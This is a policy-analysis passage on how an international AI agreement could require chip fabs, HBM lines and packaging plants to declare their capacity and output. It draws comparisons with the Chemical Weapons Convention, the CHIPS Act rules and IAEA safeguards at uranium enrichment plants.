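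The last hard case is AI chips without HBM, such as the Cerebras and Groq processors mentioned earlier. In September 2025 Nvidia, a much larger company, announced the Rubin CPX, an AI processor that uses the cheaper type of memory found on gaming cards. The announced design has a single die, so it also would not need advanced packaging to join dies together. All of these chips would escape declarations that covered only HBM and packaging lines.

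A process rule for logic fabs would cover the Rubin CPX. Groq said in 2023 that Samsung would make the successor to its first chip on a 4-nanometre process, so the rule would cover that chip too. Groq's first chip is the reason for the second half of the combined rule, which would require the fab that made it to declare even if the fab's process was too old to put it on the list.

### Who declares: host, owner or designer

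A Blackwell accelerator made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan has an American designer, and the Arizona fab has a Taiwanese owner. The American and Taiwanese governments could each obtain only some of the records.

The state where a plant stands is the natural one to declare it, because that state can send in police, demand records in its own courts and let foreign inspectors in. Under a host-state rule, the United States would declare TSMC's Phoenix fab, Ireland would declare Intel's plant in Leixlip, and Japan would declare Micron's in Hiroshima. The host state should also report the goods inside a plant, such as dies in a packaging plant, even if they already belong to a customer like Nvidia.

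Reporting by owner would be messier than reporting by host country. TSMC holds 70 percent of the Dresden venture, and the German companies Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch company NXP hold 10 percent each. Under an owner-based rule, the governments of Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands would all have a claim to declare the same fab. Under a host-based rule, Germany would declare it, possibly through the European Union. Nuclear safeguards offer a model for declaring through the EU, because its non-nuclear-weapon states share one agreement with the IAEA, and Euratom, the European nuclear community, is also a party to it (IAEA, *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols*, 2023).

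The host-state rule has two weak points. Some hosts know little about the plants on their territory and would mostly pass on what the company told them. Foreign owners may also distrust the host. SK Hynix, for example, has a large DRAM fab in Wuxi, China. If that fab became declarable, a South Korean company would have to give its production figures to the Chinese government, which has its own memory makers to support. Such a company might prefer to report directly to the international body and have the host only confirm that the plant exists and admit inspectors.

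The owner's home state is most useful as a backup for declaring plants that the host country would not. If a company from a member state owned a fab in a country outside the agreement, the host country would not declare it. Nuclear safeguards agreements commonly cover activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere. A chip agreement could go further and require each member to declare plants that its companies control in non-member states.

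The designer's state has information that the other two may lack. A foundry knows which pattern it prints on a wafer, but it may not know how fast the finished chip will be or what the customer will sell it as. The United States could ask Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for their orders from each foundry and submit those separately. If Northlake declared 6,000 AI wafers and its customers' orders came to 9,000, one of the two lists would be wrong. A cheating foundry would therefore need its customers to lie too, though the second list would mean extra paperwork for honest companies.

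### Taiwan

Taiwan has plants in all three classes, including most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs and packaging lines. A production declaration system that left them out would miss most of the world's AI chips. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China, a founding member under the draft treaty, claims it as part of its territory.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan state that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept both routine and challenge inspections. They say Taiwan follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in this way, without having signed it. However, the Republic of China (Taiwan's formal name) ratified the NPT in 1970, according to the White House, and the United States still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by it. The nuclear arrangement therefore began with a ratified treaty, which a chip agreement would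 not have.

The drafters are right that the inspections rest on a three-way agreement. The IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States signed it in Vienna on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. The IAEA published the full text as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). Under a 1955 agreement, the United States already had the right to check how Taiwan used American-supplied nuclear equipment and material. The 1971 agreement suspended that right for any item the IAEA was safeguarding. If the IAEA could no longer safeguard an item, the item would come off the agency's list and the American right would resume.

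That list works much as a chip register might. The two governments jointly notify the IAEA of each transfer from the United States, normally within two weeks of arrival. They state the quantity of material or the type and capacity of equipment, the sender, and the recipient. The IAEA then has 30 days to list the items or explain that it cannot safeguard them. New fissionable material counts as listed as soon as a plant produces it. If the parties disagree about the amount, the IAEA's figure stands until they settle the matter. A government can move listed material to a plant that is new to the IAEA only after the IAEA accepts the plant.

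Much of this would carry over easily to chips. AI dies could count as declared stock once they passed their first test, and Taiwan could require foundries to ship them only to packaging plants on the list. But the 1971 agreement lists some facilities only while they contain or process listed material. That rule would work less well for chips, because a fab could drop off the list between batches of AI wafers.

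The 2013 agreement is wider and requires IAEA safeguards on all of Taiwan's nuclear activities. Applying the 1971 agreement to all of them satisfies this requirement. By 2013 the United States had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which stand in for embassies, signed the 2013 agreement. It took effect on 22 June 2014, according to *Agreement for Cooperation Between TECRO-AIT Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, a page from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

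It also requires the two sides to arrange an equivalent immediately, either with the IAEA or on their own, if the IAEA stops applying safeguards. Until that arrangement was working, the American side could review plant designs, require records and send inspectors to every place they needed to see. Taiwan's office would have to approve the inspectors, but could not unreasonably refuse them.

The IAEA deals with Taiwan's status in footnotes. Its 2023 list of safeguards agreements has no entry for Taiwan among the states, but in a note the agency says that it applies safeguards "for Taiwan, China" under the 1971 agreement and an older one. The older agreement covers a research reactor, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with agreements in force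 and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. In another footnote, the agency says that its wording implies no opinion on anyone's legal status. A chip agreement could use similar footnotes, or list plants by site and operator without naming the state.

The signature would be much harder to arrange. The IAEA signed in 1971 with a government that the United States still recognised, and the 2013 agreement builds on that document. A new chip organisation would have no such document and might be unable to sign with Taiwan. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention because of its political status, according to the White House, and for the same reason it cannot join the four main multilateral export-control groups. The American half of the nuclear arrangement would be easier to copy, because the two representative offices could sign a chip agreement as they did the nuclear one.

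But an agreement between those two offices would leave out China. In the nuclear case, the IAEA can give the United States information about safeguards in Taiwan on request, but the agreements give Beijing no such right. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China each to be able to verify compliance independently. Taiwan would have strong reasons to keep Chinese government inspectors out of TSMC's fabs, and China would have little reason to accept an American summary of what was inside. A tolerable compromise might be to have inspectors from third countries send the same figures to Washington and Beijing. China could still object to any text Taiwan had signed, or insist on declaring the plants itself, which Taiwan would refuse.

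Taiwan would also be in a stronger bargaining position than it was over nuclear power. In 1971 it accepted conditions on the equipment and material it got from the United States. It is now the main producer of AI chips, and the United States is one of its biggest customers. But Taiwan's fabs depend on foreign machines, including EUV scanners from the Netherlands and many tools from American and Japanese companies. If the governments of those countries made production declarations a condition of further sales, they would have something close to the supplier's right from which the nuclear arrangement developed.

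## Capacity, output and the thresholds for declaring them

Under the combined rule, a pilot line that makes a few wafers a week would have to declare on the same terms as a fab that makes thousands a day. Drafters may want to set a minimum size. They would then have to define size, because a fab's size can be measured in several ways.

### Four true figures for one fab

Northlake declared a capacity of 30,000 wafers for the quarter and an output of 24,000. It could truthfully have declared two other figures. Suppose its owner designed Building A for six EUV scanners and has installed four so far.

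| Measure | What it means | Northlake's wafers in the quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design capacity | What the building could make with all the tools its owner planned | 45,000 |
| Installed capacity | What the tools now in place could make at full speed | 30,000 |
| Utilised capacity | How much of that the fab used, counted in wafers started | 27,000 |
| Output | Wafers finished | 24,000 |

Most of the gap between the last two figures arose because most of the wafers finished in the quarter were started in the previous one, when Northlake was less busy. Northlake also scrapped a few wafers during production.

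A company would prefer to quote 45,000 when asking for a subsidy and 24,000 when worried about a production cap. An agreement would need companies to declare at least their output and installed capacity. Output is used to count chips. Installed capacity shows how far output could rise without new tools. If Northlake ran only AI wafers, for example, it could make up to 1.26 million working dies a quarter, five times what it made. Design capacity is useful as a warning, because a company can fill an empty cleanroom much faster than it can build one.

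Companies that take money under the US CHIPS Act of 2022 must limit their expansion in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to define expansion. According to NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), companies objected that few plants always run at their full designed capacity, that output changes from quarter to quarter, and that some plants were still waiting for equipment. NIST decided to write a baseline for each existing plant into the company's funding agreement, using past measurements of capacity. If a plant is still being fitted out, the Commerce Secretary can record the planned capacity or a lower figure. An AI agreement could set baselines the same way after an initial inspection, so that everyone measures later changes at a plant from the same agreed number.

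Even installed capacity depends on what the fab is making. Some designs need more passes through the scanners than others, so Northlake's capacity might fall below 30,000 if it switched entirely to AI wafers. Chipmaking has no standard unit that avoids this problem, unlike uranium enrichment.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention sets its limits

Many ordinary chemical plants could make ingredients for weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to identify the ones that matter. Article II defines production capacity as the amount of a specific chemical that a plant could make in a year with the process it uses or, if it is not yet running, plans to use. States report the nameplate capacity, which is the output shown in test runs "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity". If there is no nameplate figure, they report the design capacity, which is the output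 that engineers calculate for the plant.

Most of this would work for a fab. Northlake's 30,000 wafers would be its nameplate capacity. Tying the figure to a specific product deals with the scanner problem, and the words about maximum quantity prevent an owner from running the test at half speed. The test run is less practical because it would take a whole quarter, and no foundry wants to give up a quarter's orders to prove its capacity to inspectors. Inspectors could use the best three months in the fab's records instead.

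Whether a civilian chemical site has to declare depends on how much of a chemical it handles, though, not on its capacity. Capacity does help determine whether a plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility, because the definition leaves out plants that can make less than one tonne a year. The thresholds for civilian sites depend on the chemical's schedule, or list. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

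| Chemicals | Site declares above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with a star | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
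| Unlisted organic chemicals in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, published by the OPCW, a Schedule 2 site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the last three calendar years or expects to in the next one. A site that exceeds the threshold with one large batch must therefore be declared for the next three years. The declaration must include the site's capacity for each chemical, and the state must report any extra activity at least five days before it starts. A chip agreement could easily require longer notice, because foundries schedule wafers well ahead.

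The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, says that the Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are a tenth of the levels at which inspections begin. Many sites therefore file declarations, but fewer are inspected. A chip agreement might similarly ask operators of small production lines for a short yearly form and reserve routine inspections for larger lines.

Schedule 1 contains the weapons agents and a few closely related chemicals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare. For a state's main small-scale facility, the treaty limits equipment as well as amounts. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500 litres. An inspector can check a vessel's size on any day without relying on production records. Under a similar rule for chips, a research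 line could use the short form as long as it had only a few of certain tools.

Schedule 3 sites report their output in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and copying this part of the model would be a mistake. If chip plants did the same, Northlake might report its 252,000 working dies as "100,000 to 1 million", which is far too vague to support a count of chips.

### American rules that drafters could borrow

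The CHIPS rule already has units for most of the plants in a production declaration. It measures an ordinary fab in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant in packages per year. Fabs that bond whole wafers together report stacked wafers, because they finish far fewer stacks than the wafers they start. NIST first proposed a monthly measure but switched to a yearly one after companies said a single busy or slow month could distort the figure. The rule doesn't mention memory stacks, but an HBM stacking line would presumably count as packaging.

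Under the NIST rule, a funded company makes a "material expansion" when it adds a cleanroom, production line or other physical space to an existing plant and this raises capacity by more than 5 percent of the baseline. NIST chose physical space over wafer starts as the measure because space does not fluctuate, routine upgrades don't change it, and it is easier to monitor. This measure would leave a large gap in an AI agreement. Northlake could replace its scanners with faster ones and make many more wafers in the same cleanroom without any of the increase counting as expansion. The agreement would also have to require updated declarations when the main tools changed.

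The September 2023 wording also referred only to existing plants, so some readers wondered whether a company could avoid the limit by building a new one. In December, NIST amended the definition to include any new plant.

The table shows the technical lines that the CHIPS rule and the Commerce Department's export controls draw between advanced chips and others.

| Subject | What counts as advanced | Rule |
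| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic process | Newer than the 28-nanometre generation, or any non-planar transistor | CHIPS rule, 2023 |
| Logic process | 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or any non-planar transistor | Export controls |
| DRAM | Half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less | CHIPS rule, 2023 |
| DRAM | Small memory cells, high density, or more than 3,000 vertical connections per die | Export controls, January 2025 |
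| HBM | Bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Export controls, December 2024 |
| Packaging | Advanced 3D methods, such as vertical connections through the silicon | CHIPS rule, 2023 |
| Transistor count | 30 billion or more in the finished package | Export controls, January 2025 |
| Chip performance | A rating of 4,800, or 1,600 with a high rating for the die's area | Export controls, October 2023 |

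Some of these thresholds are more durable than others. The CHIPS rule is part of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to NIST, its limit on expansion lasts ten years from the date of a company's award, so a company that received its award in 2024 is bound until 2034. The export controls are given as of January 2025. The Commerce Department revises them often, so any number taken from them needs checking against the current regulation. In January 2026, for example, the department began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips rated below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200.

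For logic fabs, the reference to transistor shape is the most useful part because an inspector can check the shape with an electron microscope, unlike a nanometre figure. Planar transistors lie flat on the silicon, while those on newer processes stand up as fins or have the gate wrapped around them.

The HBM line is simple too. When the Commerce Department introduced it, it said that every HBM stack then in production was above it.

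Transistor counts suit foundries because they can estimate the count from the die's area and their process's transistor density, even if they don't know the chip's speed. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries presume that a chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless it meets one of a few conditions, such as a trusted packager confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion).

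The performance rating is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. Ratings can be added together, so they suit limits on a total, such as those in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under one licence exception, the rule would have let a single buyer receive chips with a combined rating of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A separate exception for trusted countries would have required reporting starting at 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. Both figures are in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy that lists the rule as defunct.

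### Ten thousand chips is 200 wafers

Suppose the drafters require a plant to declare if it can make 10,000 H100-class chips a year. That is very little output for a fab, even though the chips would cost around $300 million at 2025 prices.

The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres. A standard estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts an estimate of the dies cut off by the round edge, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 dies. The true number varies a little with the shape of the die and the width of the saw cuts.

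If 80 percent of the dies work, each wafer yields about 50 working dies. Making 10,000 chips a year then takes only 200 wafers, or about 17 a month. Fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so the whole year's production would fit in eight boxes. At full speed, Northlake starts 200 wafers in about 15 hours.

Yield does not matter much. The threshold would be about 320 wafers at 50 percent yield and about 190 at 85 percent, both tiny numbers for a commercial fab.

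The choice of threshold matters for pilot lines but makes no practical difference to the big plants, which exceed any plausible limit by a factor of hundreds. The line described earlier, with 500 AI wafers a month, would pass 10,000 working dies in about two weeks. Few pilot lines for a leading-edge process run fewer than 17 wafers a month, because engineers need a steady supply of wafers to diagnose problems.

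Most wafers on a pilot line carry test patterns, so under an output threshold the line could truthfully report no AI chips for years, until it started making them. A capacity threshold would bring the line into the system from the beginning. Capacity is therefore the better trigger for any line that can run a listed process. Output would be enough for older fabs that have to declare only because they make AI chips, such as the one that made Groq's first processor.

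A short form for pilot lines would be a much safer way to reduce paperwork for research lines than raising the threshold. If lines processing up to 500 wafers a month were exempt, each could make up to 252,000 working dies a year at Northlake's yield, as many as Northlake made in the quarter.

### Splitting production to stay under the limit

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold applied to each site separately, a company with twelve sites each making 9,000 chips a year would produce 108,000 chips a year and declare none of them.

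Nobody is likely to split leading-edge fabs this way. Each site would need its own scanners and hundreds of other tools to process 180 wafers a year. An EUV scanner costs well over $100 million and can print more than 100 wafers an hour, so it would stand idle nearly all the time. Packaging is easier to split, because a line that makes 9,000 packages a year finishes about 25 a day and could fit into part of an ordinary electronics factory. But the fabs' declarations would still show where the dies had gone.

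A company could also split a plant on paper, at even lower cost, by dividing one building among several subsidiaries and calling each part a separate plant. The chemical rules deal with this by adding up the amounts from all the plants on a site. Guidance from the UK government (2025) gives the example of a site where three plants expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical. The total of 60 kilograms is below the 100-kilogram threshold, so the site files nothing. If the total were above 100 kilograms, each plant would need its own entry.

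Adding up capacity by site would leave out Northlake's Building B, which is across town, so a chip agreement should also add up capacity across all the sites that one owner controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. Chip drafters could also borrow that rule, as long as the totals included lines too small to declare on their own. Most states would then report one extra number for each class of plant, and it would often be zero.

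Production can be split over time as well. With a limit for each calendar year, a plant could make nearly 10,000 chips in December and nearly 10,000 more in January. A limit for any twelve consecutive months would prevent this. The CHIPS rule closes a similar loophole by counting additions together, so a company can't expand its capacity by 4 percent every year and claim that each expansion was too small to matter.

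The last method is to split the chip. If a treaty counted only chips with a performance rating of 4,800 or more, a designer could sell one rated at 4,700. Three or four of these would equal an H100, and a plant could make any number of them without declaring. The Commerce Department added a limit on performance per square millimetre partly to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a powerful one. For a declaration, a threshold on the total computing power of the chips a plant makes would work better, because splitting the chips doesn't change the total.

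### How each unit ages

A threshold could be set in wafers, packages, memory stacks or H100-equivalents. For the H100 itself, these units are interchangeable because each chip has one large die and five memory stacks. Making 10,000 H100s takes about 200 wafers, 10,000 packages and 50,000 stacks.

The thresholds stop being equivalent as soon as the chips change. The table below shows what would happen if drafters had set each threshold to match 10,000 H100s and the plants then switched to Nvidia's B200. It assumes that a wafer yields the same number of working dies for both chips, ignores packaging losses, and counts a B200 as 2.3 H100s, which is about right for 16-bit arithmetic.

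| Threshold | B200s allowed before declaring | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 logic wafers | 5,000 | 11,500 |
| 50,000 memory stacks | 6,250 | 14,400 |
| 10,000 packages | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 4,300 | 10,000 |

Packages are the worst unit for a threshold because designers keep putting more silicon into each one. Wafers work well in this case, but only because both Nvidia chips use closely related processes. After a move to a new process generation, each wafer holds more transistors, so the same wafer threshold allows more computing power to go undeclared.

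Memory stacks also change in size and speed, so a threshold counted in stacks would need to state the capacity per stack. The threshold could instead be set in gigabytes.

Counting output in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but the conversion rate depends on the arithmetic used. A B200 is worth 2.3 H100s on 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that on work that can use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. The Commerce Department's rating removes most of this difference by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives a ratio of roughly 2.3 in both cases.

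The unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's rating, so a plant could make some 67,000 of them before it reached 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than an H100, and this can matter more than arithmetic speed when running a finished AI model. Each H20 has six memory stacks, so about 8,300 of them would exceed a threshold of 50,000 stacks.

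It would make sense to set each plant's threshold in a unit the plant can count: wafers for logic fabs, gigabytes of HBM for stacking lines, and H100-equivalents for packaging plants. The chip designer's home state could supply the ratings that packaging plants need to convert their output to H100-equivalents.

### Who could change the numbers

Rating new chips and changing the threshold need different procedures. New ratings would be routine, perhaps needed several times a year, and a technical body could publish them without a vote by governments. Changing the threshold would change what states have agreed to do, so they would want a say in it.

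The chemical treaty shows how slow that can be. Any state can propose a technical change to the annexes. The OPCW's director-general then has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council is in favour and no state objects within another 90 days, the change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. The process can take about 14 months even when nobody objects. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of member states. Governments rarely use the procedure for the lists themselves. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), they first amended the Annex on Chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty came into force.

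Limits on AI hardware would be outdated before an uncontested 14-month revision was complete. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, the same chips could do about three and a half times as much by then. Revision under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might be faster, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

American law offers two ways to make revisions depend less on someone proposing them. The CHIPS Act requires the Commerce Secretary to reassess the technology levels for older chips at least every two years. The January 2025 export rule schedules changes in advance. For chips without HBM, its limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which loosens the rule as ordinary chips improve. An AI agreement could instead schedule limits that tighten over time unless the states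 agree to stop them. Under the draft's procedure, by contrast, each side can keep the old limit by vetoing a change.

A declaration threshold lowered fast enough to fully match the trend in algorithms would fall from 200 wafers a year to 67 after one year, 22 after two and seven after three. So few lines can run a leading-edge process that drafters could skip the schedule for logic fabs and require operators to declare every such line from the start.

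## The comparison with uranium enrichment plants

The idea of declaring chip plants draws heavily on the example of uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant can use the same machines to make reactor fuel or bomb material, and its owner keeps the machines' design secret. Even so, IAEA inspectors have inspected such plants for decades.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, so that the slightly lighter molecules with uranium-235 drift towards the centre. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands of them together into cascades. The uranium arrives in steel cylinders and leaves in others, either as enriched product or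 as depleted waste, known as tails.

### How much enrichment a bomb takes

Enrichment companies state capacity in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of separating the two isotopes:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

*F*, *P* and *T* are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and the lowercase letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the outputs are than the feed.

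The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. To produce that much at 90 percent enrichment, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, a plant has to process about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, which takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU).

A commercial plant can produce 5,400 SWU in about half a day. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) uses a reference plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. Some real plants are bigger. The one at Almelo in the Netherlands has a capacity of about 5 million SWU a year, judging by a report in WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* that an expansion of 750,000 SWU will add 15 percent.

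No operator could get bomb material that fast in practice, because the cascades in a fuel plant stop at about 5 percent. In a more realistic scenario from Goldston and colleagues, the operator re-pipes one of the plant's eight units so that nine cascades feed a tenth, which produces 94 percent enriched uranium. The other seven units go on making 5 percent material to feed the re-piped unit. The plant could then make enough for 12 bombs a month. Most of the enrichment work goes into making the fuel. In their idealised calculation, a bomb takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium but only 1,200 from uranium already at 5 percent.

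The amount that matters at a chip fab is similarly small. The enrichment work needed for one bomb is about 1/740 of the reference plant's annual capacity. Northlake's AI dies would go into about 480,000 accelerators a year, and 1/740 of that is about 650. If each matched a B200, those 650 could do 10^24 operations in just under three weeks. That is the upper limit for a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

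### What the operator reports and what inspectors check

Safeguards at an enrichment plant start with its design. The state sends the IAEA a questionnaire covering the plant's owner, purpose, layout, main equipment, yearly capacity and expected throughput, and how the operator will measure its uranium. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, inspectors can visit before any concrete is poured. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans and look for features the plans don't show, such as an extra pipe.

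The IAEA draws up a list of essential equipment, which at a centrifuge plant includes the centrifuges, vacuum pumps and special power supplies. It treats the plant as able to operate from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that it has been removed or disabled. A chip agreement could easily apply the same rule to lithography scanners and other main tools.

Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts for each part of the plant, and the state passes on regular reports, often monthly, of the uranium that came in and went out. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It makes 1,111 kilograms of product at 4 percent, containing 44.4 kilograms of uranium-235, and 8,889 kilograms of tails at 0.3 percent, containing 26.7 kilograms. The product and tails together account for all the uranium and uranium-235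 the plant received. If the operator secretly removed 100 kilograms of product, the accounts would be short by 100 kilograms of uranium and 4 kilograms of uranium-235.

At some plants, the IAEA also calculates how much separative work the declared amounts would have taken and compares it with the plant's capacity. A large gap would mean the plant had time to make something else.

Once a year the operator takes a full inventory, and inspectors check it. Stopping a centrifuge plant for this is too expensive, so inspectors may watch staff swap the cylinders connected to the cascades for cylinders the IAEA has already verified. During the year, the IAEA wants every cylinder that enters or leaves to be available for checking, and it verifies at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random. Inspectors weigh cylinders on the operator's own scales, after testing the scales with weights they keep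 under seal. They measure the enrichment with radiation detectors and send a smaller number of samples to a laboratory, which gives more accurate results.

Random checks only work if the operator can't adjust the records once it knows which cylinder the inspectors have picked. Some plants therefore use a "mailbox", a secure place under IAEA control where the operator enters each day what it has received, processed and shipped, and can't take an entry back. The operator then keeps each cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time, in case inspectors arrive at short notice and ask for it. Boyer, Gordon and Jo reported in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006) that some plants that make reactor fuel had already used mailboxes for two decades. They recommended combining mailboxes with surprise visits at enrichment plants to catch undeclared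 production.

Mailboxes would suit chip plants well. A fab already keeps a computer record of every wafer, so a daily entry would take little extra work, and the fab could hold finished wafers for a day or two before shipping them. Customers would dislike the delay, but it is short compared with the three months a wafer spends in production.

The accounts lose much of their value when checks stop. The IAEA (2025) reported that, by early September 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports or updated design information for any plant since the military attacks on its nuclear sites that June. Inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA (2026) was still offering to discuss how inspectors could reach the damaged sites. It warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them. A similar gap at a working fab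 such as Northlake would get worse every day, because the fab makes about 2,800 working AI dies a day.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Cylinder checks would not catch an operator who connected undeclared cylinders or rearranged the pipes to make bomb material. To rule that out, inspectors have to go into the cascade halls. But someone who learned enough there about the centrifuges' design could help a competitor or another country's weapons programme. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements about such issues, especially access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

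In November 1980, the six countries with the technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) set up a project with the IAEA and Euratom to settle the matter. Some governments suspected from the start that the United States really wanted to keep countries without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium at all.

The British, Dutch and West Germans ran a joint enrichment programme under a treaty signed at Almelo and tried to negotiate as a bloc, but even they struggled to agree. Walker found in declassified documents that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the Almelo plant.

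Menzel (1984) reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors work mostly outside the cascade halls and enter them only occasionally, but without warning, so an operator who has changed the piping can't count on having time to change it back. Once inside, they compare the pipes with the design and look for places where someone could add or remove uranium. Radiation measurements on a pipe can show whether the gas inside is highly enriched, so inspectors don't have to examine a centrifuge.

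The IAEA's current guidance divides activities in the hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch, and those the operator should hide from them. A plant can have a fixed inspection route that passes the relevant pipes but keeps secret equipment out of sight. The operator may use curtains or covers only if restricting where inspectors go would not protect the secret. The most sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in storage that both the state and the IAEA have sealed.

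The project also wanted the same rules for every country with the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. This mattered commercially because no company wanted to host inspectors if its competitors didn't have to. Chipmakers would probably insist on equal rules too.

The precedent is encouraging because it shows that companies with valuable secrets can tolerate surprise visits. But all six countries were American allies or partners, and they still took years to agree. A chip agreement would need the consent of the United States and China, each of which would see the other's inspectors as a threat.

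The approach has also needed changes. Plants have grown far larger than those the project was designed around, and the IAEA says it has added measures partly to deal with weaknesses in the original model. Goldston and colleagues describe a remaining gap, in which an operator could tell the IAEA that a unit was closed for maintenance, then re-pipe it to make bomb material. If units closed often enough, inspectors would not have the resources to visit every time. They suggest sensors that would show inspectors when a visit was worthwhile.

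### How far the comparison works for chips

Most of the reports and checks have a rough equivalent at Northlake.

| Enrichment plant | Northlake |
| --- | --- |
| Layout of the cascades, capacity in SWU | Installed tools, capacity in wafers |
| Uranium received | AI wafers started |
| Enriched uranium shipped | Working AI dies shipped |
| Tails in storage | Rejected dies |
| Cylinders held for random checks | Finished wafers held for random checks |
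| Search for changed piping | Search for wafers missing from the records |

The number of plants is similar too. In 2012, the world had 18 working civilian enrichment plants and three planned ones, in 11 countries, while the earlier table of chip sites has about thirty entries. Ownership also crosses borders in both industries. Urenco, which grew out of the British, Dutch and German programme, has enrichment plants in those three countries and in the United States, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2024* (2025).

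Enrichment plants and chip fabs can both build up stocks that make later misuse quicker. A country with a store of uranium enriched to 5 percent has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A chipmaker with a store of tested dies has finished the slowest part of making accelerators and needs only memory and packaging.

Secrecy may be no greater an obstacle for chips than it was for uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker was writing about data centers and their chips, not fabs, but the locations of most large fabs are already public.

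A major political weakness of the comparison is that nuclear safeguards are strictest for countries without nuclear weapons, while a chip agreement would have to be strict with the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to put all their nuclear plants under safeguards. They voluntarily offer some for inspection, including an enrichment plant in China, but they are more used to inspecting others than to hosting inspectors.

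#### Yield

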